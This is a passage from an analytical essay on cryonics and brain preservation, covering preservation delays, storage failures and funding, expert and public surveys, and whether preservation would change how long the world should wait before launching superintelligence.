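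The worst cases are when someone dies with nobody there to call for help. Benjamin found that 54% of these patients were "straight frozen", meaning they were frozen without antifreeze, so ice formed throughout their tissue. About half of those who died unattended had been at home alone, and about 40% died by suicide.

These deaths also usually lead to an autopsy. Alcor sends lawyers to ask for a limited autopsy, or for a brain scan instead of dissection, but the medical examiner decides. Alcor now sells a service that checks on members at least once a day, and some members use phone apps that raise an alarm if they fail to press a button. These can shorten the delay, but they can't ensure that a team is present at death.

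The Cryonics Institute does not send its own teams to start the cooling. Its members can hire an outside company, which costs about twice as much as the preservation. Others rely on relatives or a local funeral director. Because the Institute stores more people than any other organisation, the typical patient worldwide was probably treated more slowly than the typical patient in Alcor's records.

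Low uptake contributes to these delays. One of Benjamin's interviewers guessed that a team covering the whole of Texas might see one or two cases a year, which is too few to stay in practice. A company that travels nationwide gets more practice but arrives later. Benjamin favours local teams that build relationships with nearby hospitals, and he works for Biostasis Technologies, which wants to set standards and train these teams. If many more people signed up, local teams would have enough cases to become good at the work, so uptake and quality, which are both low now, could rise together.

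### What case records and scans show

Alcor compares cases using the S-MIX, a score that Perry and de Wolf (2020) introduced in *The S-MIX* to measure a patient's total exposure to ischaemia, the loss of blood supply. It converts the time between the heart stopping and the body reaching 0 °C into an equivalent time without oxygen at normal body temperature, so a lower score is better. Cooling slows the damage. If reaction rates halve for every 10 °C of cooling, an hour at 17 °C counts as 15 minutes at 37 °C. In one Alcor case, the patient took 7 hours and 10 minutes to reach 0 °C, but cooling and the other measures reduced the score to 1 hour and 48 minutes.

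Benjamin went through the mostly paper records of Alcor's cases from 1967 to 2020. The scores were roughly flat over time and had, if anything, become slightly worse, although most people in the field assumed that cases had improved. Leaving out the unattended deaths improved the trend only a little.

The result did not surprise Benjamin, who mostly blames the way people carried out the procedures. He had seen the same problem in satellite operations, where one satellite kept failing until managers made clear who was responsible for each part of the system. In Alcor's files, temperature loggers had stopped working, readings were missing and some handwriting was illegible. Cases with poor records also tended to have poor scores. Careless teams may have done both the procedures and the record-keeping badly, or missing data may just have distorted the scores. Benjamin says he can't yet tell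 which.

His interviewers, Max Marty and Daniel Walters, pointed out that the score leaves out much of what matters, including drugs that protect the brain, better antifreeze and anything that happens below 0 °C. It also counts a tired volunteer's chest compressions the same as a machine's. They worried that people concentrate on the S-MIX because nobody has managed to measure anything else.

These criticisms are fair, but they don't remove the problem. Alcor's chemistry has clearly improved, since the first patients had no chance of vitrification and recent ones do. But the S-MIX covers the stage before the antifreeze goes in, when delay makes the brain harder to perfuse. Teams have not become faster at cooling patients, so half a century of better chemical solutions has helped less than it could have.

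CT scans give more direct evidence about the brain. Since 2011 Alcor has scanned most of its head-only patients after cooling, to see where antifreeze reached and where ice formed. A brain frozen without antifreeze shows ice everywhere. In 2023 Benjamin was comparing the scans with the S-MIX scores, and the only firm result was that the match was imperfect. The scans cannot show synapses, so a brain that looks free of ice might still fail Hayworth's test of whether its neurons can be traced.

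Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* quotes newer results from Alcor's newsletter. In experiments on pig kidneys, about 40% of the kidneys vitrified with very little ice, while the other 60% had small crystals in the inner part, which is hardest to perfuse. Kidneys differ from brains, but they are much smaller, and these came from laboratory work rather than from patients who had been through a long decline. Alcor has bought an instrument to measure how much ice corresponds to a given shade on a scan, which should make its future case reports more informative.

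Oregon Cryonics used to be unusually frank about its own work. A notice on Live Forever Club's page *Oregon Cryonics*, last updated in January 2020, described its storage as "very crude" and probably "not preserving any of the mind", partly because patients died so far away. Its procedure already combined aldehydes with antifreeze, but the method alone could not make up for the distance and the lack of staff and equipment.

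Delay should lower a member's estimate of the rescue probability. The median doctor's estimate of a 25% chance of revival assumed that preservation was done well. If a member has a 50% chance of being preserved well, and no chance of revival otherwise, the figure falls to 12.5%. In the earlier example, signing up would then add about 30 expected years instead of 60. That could still be worth the money to someone who can afford it, but members have good reason to move closer to a provider when they become ill.

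### Assisted dying

Legal assisted dying removes much of the uncertainty about when a patient will die. When the patient chooses the day, the team can set up its equipment beforehand, agree a plan with the doctors and begin minutes after the declaration of death. This is especially important for Nectome's method, which must begin very soon after the heart stops. The patient may also be able to die near the facility, and before the last stages of an illness have damaged the brain.

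The details of the law affect how much time the team saves. In Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since 1997, patients must take the drugs themselves, and some take hours to die. In Canada a doctor or nurse usually injects the drugs, and death follows within minutes. Both require the patient to be capable of deciding, which excludes many people with advanced dementia. Oregon also requires a prognosis of six months or less.

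Health Canada counted 15,343 assisted deaths in 2023, or 4.7% of all deaths in the country. If the share were the same in every country, and all those patients chose preservation and were eventually revived, the best wait would lengthen by about six months, as in the earlier example of one death in twenty. Assisted dying could make preservation far more dependable for the people who use it, but most dying people would not benefit unless assisted dying became much more common.

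### What the law allows

The law generally treats a person in storage as a corpse. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* refers to "Human Remains", and its magazine describes cryonics as legally one more way to dispose of the dead. This has helped the organisations, since they may carry out on a dead body an unproven procedure that no regulator would let them try on a living patient. But it also means they must wait for a declaration of death, and the patient has no rights of their own while in storage.

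Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted Alcor to preserve him before the tumour destroyed more of his brain. He asked the California courts to allow this before his legal death and to protect those who helped him from prosecution. In *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* (1992), an appeals court refused. The requirement to wait for legal death is still the largest legal obstacle to good preservation, because the best results in animals came from chemically fixing the brain while the heart was beating.

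Americans usually give their bodies to a cryonics organisation under the same laws that let people donate them to medical schools. Relatives do not always honour the donation. Orville Richardson of Iowa had signed up with Alcor, but his brother and sister buried him when he died in 2009. An appeals court ruled in Alcor's favour in 2010 and ordered the siblings to allow his exhumation, but he had been buried for more than a year by then, far too long for much of his brain to be saved.

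Some countries do not allow cryonic storage. French law provides for burial, cremation or donation to science, and the country's highest administrative court confirmed in 2006 that a family could not keep two bodies frozen at home. A French member of a foreign organisation can be stored only if they leave the country before death or their body is taken abroad afterwards.

### Early failures in storage

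Only one of the first three people frozen in the hope of revival is still in storage. *Cryonics* magazine describes all three cases. Sarah Gilbert went into storage in April 1966, after embalming and several weeks in a mortuary refrigerator. James Bedford followed in January 1967. His team had planned to replace his blood with an antifreeze solution, but he died earlier than expected, before the pump was ready, so they injected what they could. Marie Phelps-Sweet died alone in a hotel room that August and spent about three days in a mortuary freezer at −1 °C before her procedure. Storage ended within a few years for both women. Bedford is now stored at Alcor, though the magazine describes his treatment as probably little better than freezing without antifreeze.

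The worst loss happened in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. Robert Nelson, a television repairman who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept bodies in a cemetery vault there. He relied on continuing payments from relatives and donors. When these stopped, Song and Dever recount, no money was left for refrigeration and the bodies thawed. Nine people were lost during the 1970s. Bedford was not among them because his family had arranged to store him elsewhere.

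Later losses include Raymond Martinot, a French doctor, and his wife. He had kept her body in a freezer under his house from 1984, and when Martinot died in 2002, his son put him beside her. The freezer broke down in 2006, both bodies warmed up, and the son had them cremated. As at Chatsworth, the technology was simple, but it depended on a few people continuing to look after it.

### Paying for storage

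The organisations that survived stopped relying on relatives and now ask for the full price at death. They invest part of it, much as cemeteries do for the upkeep of graves. Alcor uses two linked trusts and aims to pay for storage from their income alone, leaving the capital for an eventual revival. The main trust is legally separate from Alcor's operating money, so ordinary creditors should not be able to claim it.

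CryoComparisons puts that trust at about $18 million, or roughly $73,000 for each of the 248 patients. If the trust earned 2% a year after inflation, it could spend about $360,000 a year indefinitely, or $1,450 per patient. If its investments only kept up with inflation, the same spending would exhaust it in fifty years, slightly longer than the recommended wait of 41 years in the timing model when s is 90%.

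The fund also has to be shared fairly. Whole bodies cost more to keep than heads, mostly because they take up more room in the tanks. Ralph Merkle, then on Alcor's board, worked out how to divide the costs in *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* (2012). According to *The Cost of Cryonics*, Alcor had accepted responsibility for several early patients who brought no money, and kept its costs down by using volunteers and medical supplies close to their expiry dates.

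According to the newsletter quoted by Fight Aging!, Alcor's patient trust fund is "very healthy", but its operations have struggled to keep pace. A large gift from the Rothblatt family helped in 2025, and Alcor now wants a second endowment for its running costs. It needs one because the trust can pay for nitrogen, but Alcor also needs people to order it, check the tanks and defend the patients in court. The Cryonics Institute keeps smaller reserves and depends on its costs staying low.

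### Keeping patients cold

The case of Bredo Morstøl, a Norwegian whose grandson had him frozen without antifreeze, illustrates the daily work of storage. He was kept at a storage company in California, then for many years on dry ice in a shed near Nederland, Colorado, which held an annual festival in his honour. In 2023 Alcor moved him to a tank of liquid nitrogen at a hotel in Estes Park. A gauge measures the nitrogen level and how many inches boil off each day, and sends the data to Arizona. A larger tank outdoors automatically tops up the one holding his body, and a truck refills the larger tank.

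If liquid nitrogen deliveries stopped, a storage tank would stay cold only until its nitrogen boiled away. A war or a long breakdown of order would threaten every tank in the affected region at about the same time.

A newer kind of tank would increase this dependence but reduce damage. A body cooled from about −140 °C to −196 °C can crack, because different tissues shrink at different rates. Intermediate-temperature storage keeps the body at about −140 °C instead. Alcor received a tank of this kind for 14 heads in 2008, and the Cryonics Society reports that the Swiss foundation received the first one for a whole body in August 2026. The foundation is still testing it.

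The new tank contains less nitrogen, may need more frequent refills, and relies on sensors and electrical controls. Someone who hopes for biological revival might accept the added risk of a thaw to have fewer cracks. The older tank looks safer for someone who expects to be emulated after many decades, because a few cracks would matter much less to them than a thaw.

### How often storage has failed

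The timing model used a loss of 1% a year as an illustration. The historical record is too short to test that figure properly, but it allows a rough estimate. Counting organisations makes more sense than counting patients, because one bankruptcy can lose everyone in storage at once. By 2026 Alcor had existed for 54 years, the Cryonics Institute for 50 and Tomorrow Bio for six, and none had collapsed. The Cryonics Society of California, which did collapse, adds about ten years. That makes one collapse in about 120 years of operation, or about 0.8% a year.

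At that rate, about 28% of patients would be lost over forty years. But the estimate rests on a single failure, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.6% a year. Losses over the same forty years could therefore range from under 1% of patients to over 80%.

The estimate may be too low because it leaves out other small ventures of the 1960s and 1970s that also closed, but it may be too high for today's providers because the one failure happened before anyone used endowments. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival*, which updates a model that Perry published in 1990, addresses the question using Alcor's costs and investments instead of its history. Such a model can show whether the money is likely to last, but not whether a government will ban storage or a board will mismanage it.

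For the argument about AI, storage is less of a constraint than the earlier steps. A loss of 0.8% a year removes fewer than one patient in ten over a decade, while more than half of the people who die unattended have lost any chance of vitrification before they reach the tank. Storage becomes the greater worry if the world waits several decades, or if one of the two large American organisations fails. Together they hold about 96% of the patients at the three main providers, so if either collapsed, nearly half of those patients could be lost at once unless another organisation had the room and money to take them in.

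## What neuroscientists, doctors and the public say in surveys

The history of storage gives a rough failure rate, but there is no such record for revival, so estimates of whether a stored brain still holds someone's memories have to rest on expert judgement. The two figures that advocates quote most often, 40% from neuroscientists and 25% from doctors, come from surveys by the same three researchers. In both surveys, respondents were answering narrower questions than people usually assume.

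### The neuroscientists

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey emailed to two groups of researchers between August and October 2024. The first group was 305 people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, or closely related topics. The second was 4,125 people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey offered $75 to the first group and $20 to the second. Excluding addresses that no longer worked, 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, for a total of 312 people, of whom 230 finished the survey.

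The main question concerned a laboratory animal whose brain had been preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation under ideal conditions and could stay in storage indefinitely. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". They gave a median of 40% that someone could in theory use a map of its structure, and recordings from other animals of the same species, to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells before preserving it. Many neuroscientists therefore seem to suspect that structure alone leaves out something about how an individual's neurons behave, the same difficulty researchers have met in simulating the worm.

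Respondents were sharply divided on the first question, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median lies between the two groups. In the timing model, assuming a catastrophe risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait would be about 10 years if the rescue probability were 10% and about 27 years if it were 75%.

Respondents agreed more about how memories are stored than about whether they could be read out. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% thought that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Only 46% agreed that a perfect snapshot of a brain, down to its individual biomolecules, would be enough to read out a specific memory, and 32% disagreed. Asked what else might be needed, 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A scientist would need such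 context to work out what a pattern of synapses means, but its absence is less of a problem for revival because an emulation could use the pattern without anyone having interpreted it.

The engram researchers, who know most about the question, gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group. Only 25 engram researchers finished the survey, so the difference could be due to chance, but the combined figure mostly reflects the larger, more optimistic conference group.

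The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, with a 10% chance of one by 2075. At the historical failure rate of roughly 0.8% a year, more than half of the people now in storage would be lost by 2125. In the argument about AI, Zeleznikow-Johnston assumes that superintelligence would make emulation possible sooner, but the survey included no question about this.

### The doctors

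*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports the second survey, of 334 American doctors recruited in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for health professionals. The researchers wanted a mixture of specialties and recruited 150 primary care doctors and 184 others, such as neurologists, psychiatrists and anaesthetists. Each doctor received $28 or $43. The researchers rejected 41 people who answered in less than three minutes. They don't report how many doctors saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

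The doctors considered a hypothetical elderly patient with a sound mind who wanted preservation and received it within minutes of a cardiac arrest. In this scenario, scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses and the distribution of its key molecules. The doctors estimated the probability that much of the information behind memory and personality had survived, so that future technology might revive the patient. Their median estimate was 25.5%, and medians by specialty ranged from about 20% to 30%. On a simpler question, 28% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, while 47% found it implausible.

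The question was whether revival might be possible, not whether it would happen, although people often shorten the result to a 25% chance of revival. A doctor could answer 25% and still expect the storage company to fail or future people not to bother reviving anyone. Some doctors may have read the question loosely and allowed for those risks in their answers. If they didn't, the 25% chance of revival in the earlier examples is too high for a typical member, even before considering the quality of the preservation.

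The same doctors were more willing to help with preservation than one might expect from their estimates. About 71% would allow a colleague to prescribe a blood thinner to a dying patient purely to improve preservation, and 12% would not. If a patient had chosen assisted dying and was already unconscious, 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation before the heart stopped, and 29% thought it should not.

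### How far bias could have raised the estimates

All three researchers work in the field they asked about. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* reports that Zeleznikow-Johnston is affiliated with the Brain Preservation Foundation, that McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, and that Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Bio and owns shares in it. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* that he wants preservation to work and had hoped for results like these. He and his colleagues published their questions and the doctors' raw answers, and he invites sceptics to repeat the work, but no independent team appears to have done so yet.

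Self-selection is probably a bigger problem for the survey of doctors than for the survey of neuroscientists. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to reply. More than nine in ten neuroscientists didn't respond, though, so the sample could still be unusual in other ways. The doctors' invitation had "preservation procedures post declaration of death" in its title. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, so if they were also more likely to take part, the median estimate is too high. But that correlation was weak (0.26), and some sceptics may have taken part for the money or to register their disapproval.

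The survey's wording could also have affected the answers. The doctors read a page of background written by advocates, and all of them answered the questions in the same order. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues argue that respondents were not simply agreeing with them, because the estimates were low and there was substantial opposition on several questions. That is a fair argument, but it can't show that doctors would have estimated 25% rather than 15% after reading a neutral introduction.

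Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also compare the doctors' estimate with survival after CPR. About 22% of people who receive CPR outside a hospital survive long enough to be admitted. As they acknowledge, that figure is the share of past patients who survived, whereas the estimate for preservation reflects doubt about whether it can work at all. If preserved brains keep the necessary information, most well-preserved patients might be recoverable, and if they don't, perhaps none would be. The timing model gives the same expected years of life whether the estimate is treated as a share of patients or as the chance that preservation works. But the difference would be serious for a government that delayed a launch partly because of preservation, since it could not count on a quarter of the dead being revived.

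### Why 40% and 25% should not be multiplied

The 40% and 25% figures are better seen as two groups' answers to overlapping questions. The doctors' 25% estimate of the chance of revival already reflects doubt about whether the information survives, so multiplying it by 40% to get a 10% overall chance would count that doubt twice.

The neuroscientists' two answers also overlap. An emulation that reproduced an animal's memories would have to contain them, so the chance that both decoding and emulation are possible is close to the chance of emulation alone. Multiplying the two estimates, 41% and 40%, would understate the chance of both.

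Storage and revival are separate steps, so their probabilities can be multiplied if each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose half of all members are preserved well, 92% of those remain in storage after ten years, and after a good launch there is an 80% chance that somebody revives a patient whose brain still holds the information. A member's probability of rescue is then about 15% using the neuroscientists' median of 40%, or about 9% using the doctors' 25.5%. In the earlier example, signing up would add between 23 and 35 expected years instead of 60. The values for the later steps are illustrative, but any reasonable choice would put the final figure well below either median.

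In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie argues that the probability of each later step depends heavily on whether the basic premise of preservation is sound. If scientists decoded a memory from a preserved brain, for instance, more people would sign up, organisations would raise money more easily, and future doctors would have a better reason to attempt revival. Multiplying several pessimistic guesses, each made without assuming that the previous step worked, therefore gives a figure that is too low.

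### What the public knows and wants

*Attitudes and Acceptance Toward the Technology of Cryonics in Germany* (2014) reports the most carefully sampled national survey of awareness. Kaiser and colleagues questioned 1,000 people aged 16 to 69 online and weighted the answers to represent the population. Of these, 47% had heard of cryonics and 22% could imagine it for their own bodies. The 22% figure doesn't show how many people plan to be cryopreserved, and the questionnaire, published as *Representative population survey*, described cryonics in two sentences and gave no price.

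In a 2018 YouGov poll, 13% of Britons said they would undergo cryonic preservation if money were no object. Willingness ranged from 25% among people aged 18 to 24 to 4% among those aged 65 and over. Since most people who die are old, uptake over the next decade or two could be much lower than 13% even if preservation were free. It might rise later if today's young people stay interested as they age.

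Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra found much more enthusiasm in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (2021). (The third author is the same Kendziorra, whose name the journal misspelt.) They advertised on Craigslist in 36 American cities in July 2020, offered a chance to win a $100 gift card, and analysed 1,478 responses. About 75% of respondents had heard of cryonics, 20% had not signed up but were interested, and 6% intended to be preserved. The sample was young and poor, with a median age of 33, and the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which probably attracted people who were already curious. Another American poll, described by the advocacy site Lifespan.io in *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, asked people what they would like done with their bodies after death, and only 3%, or about 36 people, chose cryonics.

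Few people seem to want cryonics banned. In the Craigslist sample, 4% thought it should be illegal, 59% disagreed and 36% were unsure. Some respondents (14%) overestimated the opposition, believing that most people would support a ban. A representative sample might be less tolerant, but there is no sign of hostility widespread enough to stop a government from allowing preservation.

Far more people say they are interested in cryonics than sign up for it. The British result would mean that about seven million adults are willing, while Alcor had 42 British members in 2022. Gillett and colleagues calculate that if 6% of Americans intend to be preserved, only about one in 6,800 of that group has made arrangements.

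Part of this gap comes from the survey itself. Of the respondents who intended to be preserved, 81% had taken no steps to formalise the decision, which leaves about 17 who said they had. If those 17 represented the same share of American adults as of the survey's respondents, nearly three million people would have formalised the decision, but there are only a few thousand members. Some of the 17 may only have told their families, which the survey counted as formalising the decision. Others may have answered carelessly, so percentages this small are a poor basis for estimating demand.

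Even if every Briton who said they were willing meant it, the effect on the timing model's best wait would be modest. If 13% of people who died were preserved and each had a 25% chance of revival, the rescue probability for the population would be about 3%. With a catastrophe risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year, that would lengthen the best wait by about four months.

### Why most people are unwilling, and why the willing don't sign up

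Most people do not want cryonics, and most of those who say they do never arrange it. Disbelief is a large part of why most people don't want it. According to YouGov, 70% of Britons think that nobody frozen so far will ever be revived, and only 6% of that group would accept preservation. Of the 14% who expect some of those already frozen to be revived, 48% would accept it. Better evidence might therefore persuade many more people, although some believers may be optimistic because they already liked the idea. It would not persuade everyone, because about half of those who expect cryonics to work still don't want it.

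Disbelief doesn't fully explain why so few people sign up for cryonics. In the American sample, 44% thought there was a good chance that it would work, yet hardly any had signed up. Gillett and colleagues asked respondents why they hadn't, and let them choose several answers.

| Reason for not having signed up | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had never thought about it until now | 49% |
| Too expensive | 39% |
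| Too complex, or don't know how | 23% |
| Could do it later | 18% |
| Do not trust the providers | 7% |
| Social stigma | 5% |

Cost is a barrier for some people. In a sample where almost a third earned less than $20,000 a year, 37% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if cryonics cost the same as cremation. *An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger, 1998), an earlier internet survey with 517 responses, also found that a lower price was the most persuasive change on offer. But these answers are about hypothetical prices, and many people don't know the real ones. 40% of the American respondents guessed less than $25,000, which is below the usual range. YouGov told Britons to ignore the cost, so price cannot be why the other 87% did not say yes.

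Inattention and procrastination better fit the gap between interest and membership. Half the American respondents had never considered signing up, and others found it complicated or thought it could wait. The Cryonics Society's survey found similar delay even among sympathisers. Young people can easily put off a decision about their own death, and respondents under 30 were the most likely to have no plans for their bodies. But some people who say "later" may mean "no" and be too polite to say so, and a single survey can't distinguish them from people who are procrastinating. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same people again after a year or two, preferably after offering some of them help with the paperwork.

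Cryonicists also tell stories about spouses, usually wives, who talk their partners out of signing up, but none of these surveys included a question about whether a partner had objected. The British figures make such conflicts likely, since 18% of men but only 9% of women would accept preservation. If partners' views were unrelated, about nine in ten willing men married to women would have a wife who was not willing. Couples' views are probably more alike than that, and a wife who doesn't want preservation herself may not object to her husband choosing it. In the American survey, 45% worried about waking without their loved ones, and 29% would be more likely to sign up if their loved ones did. So a partner's decision not to sign up could put someone off even if the partner didn't object.

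Only 5% of respondents gave stigma as a reason, although 45% thought that most people consider cryonics weird. The 5% figure is weak evidence that stigma matters little, because people often underestimate how much others influence them. Someone who has never thought about cryonics, for example, may have ignored it partly because nobody they know takes it seriously. People may also overestimate how much others disapprove, since about 32% believed that most people think cryonics is a scam, while only 8% expressed distrust of the providers.

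There is little evidence that religion is a main reason people decline cryonics. In the American sample, people who believed in an afterlife were slightly less enthusiastic about cryonics, but the correlation was under 0.1. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, 42% of non-religious Britons and between 38% and 42% of religious ones said they would like to live forever without ageing. Devout people may have strong objections, but these differences are too small to explain why nearly everyone declines. Fear of death was also unrelated to interest in cryonics, though respondents who feared death worried more about the procedure.

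Some people do not want a much longer life, and this may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) found that most Americans said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live decades longer. YouGov's *One in six Britons want to live forever* (2018) reported that 40% of Britons would not want to live past 100 and that 17% would choose to live forever. The second figure rose to 41% when the question promised that they would stop ageing and keep their mental abilities. Even people who like the idea may not give up much for it. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, only 16% said they would delay retirement to gain ten healthy years.

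This reluctance also weakens the personal case for speed. In the timing model, everyone wants an average of 1,400 more years and loses them by dying before the launch. Someone who wants to die at 90 loses very little if superintelligence arrives too late to prevent it. If many people feel that way, and would still feel that way if offered a youthful body, preservation would save fewer people than its advocates hope, but the delay would also deprive fewer people of something they wanted.

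### Whether preservation would change views on the pace of AI

None of these surveys asked whether having preservation available would change respondents' views on how fast companies should develop AI, and no published survey seems to have asked this. The nearest evidence comes from the Cryonics Society, which reports that cryonicists rank advanced AI among the threats they fear most, above social or economic collapse. But people who fear AI can still want it soon, and many cryonicists belong to communities that discuss the dangers of AI, so they may have been worried before they took an interest in cryonics.

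To find out whether the option of preservation changes how long people would wait for superintelligence, researchers would need an experiment that kept the danger of AI the same and varied only whether people who died during the wait could be preserved. They could tell a representative sample that superintelligence would probably end ageing and most disease, that launching it now would carry a 15% risk of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. A random half would also learn that anyone who died before the launch could be preserved for free, with a 50% chance of revival if the launch went well. Everyone would then answer the question, "How many years, if any, should the world wait before launching it?"

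A starting risk of 15% would make this a clear test, because the timing model then recommends an immediate launch for the first group and, if everyone accepts preservation, a wait of about four years for the second. With a much higher risk, most people might want a long wait with or without preservation, so reading about it could do little to change their answers. A third group could read about treatments that slow ageing without superintelligence, which would show whether people respond to preservation itself or to any news that fewer people will die. Comparing separate groups would be better than asking the same people before and after they read about preservation, because people asked twice could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

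Each group would need about 1,600 people to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who favour waiting. After respondents have chosen a date, researchers should also ask whether they would accept preservation for themselves or want it for their parents. If only those who would accept it favoured a longer wait, its uptake would limit its effect on opinion. If people who would refuse it also favoured a longer wait because others could be saved, it might influence the debate about AI long before many people signed up.

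## Whether preservation would change how developers and voters behave

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence on whether preservation would make people more patient is indirect. It comes from what developers say about their reasons for hurrying, what people who want preservation think about AI, and how people reacted when the head of a leading AI company called for a slower pace in September 2026. Preservation can weaken only one reason for haste, that people will die during a delay, so its effect on behaviour depends on how many people have that reason and how much weight they give it.

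### Why developers hurry

Of the motives for hurrying, profit has the clearest evidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that the development of AI is "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces". Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". His company, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, says that people expect the listing to exceed two trillion dollars. A company with that much to justify to investors can't easily let its competitors pull ahead for a year, even if dying people could be preserved.

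A desire for power is harder to document because few people admit to one. In the January essay, Amodei names AI companies themselves as a source of danger. In the passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he points out that they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. This is evidence that the companies have the opportunity to gain power, but not that they are hurrying for that reason.

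Companies often cite rivalry with China when they talk to governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the American technology industry has promoted the idea of a race since 2017. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, some people who talk this way have legitimate fears, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Companies may therefore be using rivalry partly as a cover for seeking profit, but politicians who believe in the race will act on it regardless.

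The wish to cure disease is the motive closest to the argument about preservation, and Amodei has written about it most personally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that he began as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medical research. A chief executive has obvious reasons to tell such a story, and in 2024 he acknowledged that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. But he tells it in two essays that argue for slowing down, so even if it is entirely sincere, a person can evidently want cures badly and still want to wait for them.

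There is very little public evidence that developers are hurrying to save their own lives. Zeleznikow-Johnston, whose argument such evidence would help, thinks money and power are likelier motives. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a middle-aged executive has a 0.3% chance of dying in the next year. If the executive cared only about living to enjoy a good launch, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If that risk is 10% and a year of safety research cuts it by a tenth, the delay would lower it by one percentage point. Selfish executives who believed those figures should therefore favour delay even without preservation. Preservation with a 50% chance of revival would halve the required reduction to about 0.15 points, which would matter only to someone who thinks a year of safety research barely lowers the risk.

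The calculation assumes that the whole industry waits. A company that stops while its competitors carry on gives up its lead and may reduce the danger very little. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the problem as a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one version, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Preservation might slightly increase the harm from losing control, since people in storage would die too, but it would give neither player a reason to trust the other.

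Zeleznikow-Johnston falls back on the argument that the daily death toll gives developers a respectable reason to cite for haste, even if it isn't their real one. This is plausible, but preservation would leave them with other respectable reasons. Andreessen, who called deaths from delay a form of murder, has also written that the greatest danger of AI is that China achieves global dominance. Someone who needs a public justification for haste could drop the argument about deaths and keep using the one about China.

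### A dispute about how much cryonics matters

In 2025, LessWrong readers debated preservation and acceleration in the comments on *Winning the power to lose*, an essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace. One commenter favoured faster AI because it could save billions of living people, and thought this justified a tiny increase in the risk of extinction, but not a large one. This commenter argued that cryonics could not replace faster AI, because most people would never sign up and because a cure for ageing would spare them the misery of growing old as well as death. An opponent who favoured a slowdown agreed that cryonics makes little difference to the overall conclusion, but suggested that very cheap cryonics might save lives at a lower cost than speeding up AI.

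The opponent thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily cut the risk greatly, perhaps by half. The advocate of speed doubted that any delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount, but admitted giving little support for this view. This disagreement matters more than the one about cryonics, as a calculation shows.

About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so a five-year pause would cost roughly 3.9% of them their chance of reaching a good launch. Suppose the pause also halves the catastrophe risk, and that the only aim is for as many of today's people as possible to reach life after the launch, including those who come back from storage. The pause is then worthwhile above a certain level of starting risk:

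| Who is preserved, and their chance of revival | The pause is worthwhile if the risk today is above |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| 13% of those who die, with a 25% chance | 7.2% |
| Everyone who dies, with a 25% chance | 5.7% |
| Everyone who dies, with a 50% chance | 3.8% |

Preservation therefore changes whether people should want the pause only if their estimate of the risk falls between the first threshold and the later ones. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should want the pause anyway, and someone who puts it at 1% should reject it even if everyone had a 50% chance of revival. At 13% uptake, the figure from YouGov's British poll, almost nobody would change their position.

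If advocates of speed are right that delay achieves little, preservation matters even less. Suppose five years of work lowered a 10% risk only to 9.9%. More than 97% of the people who died during those five years would have to be revived for the pause to be worthwhile.

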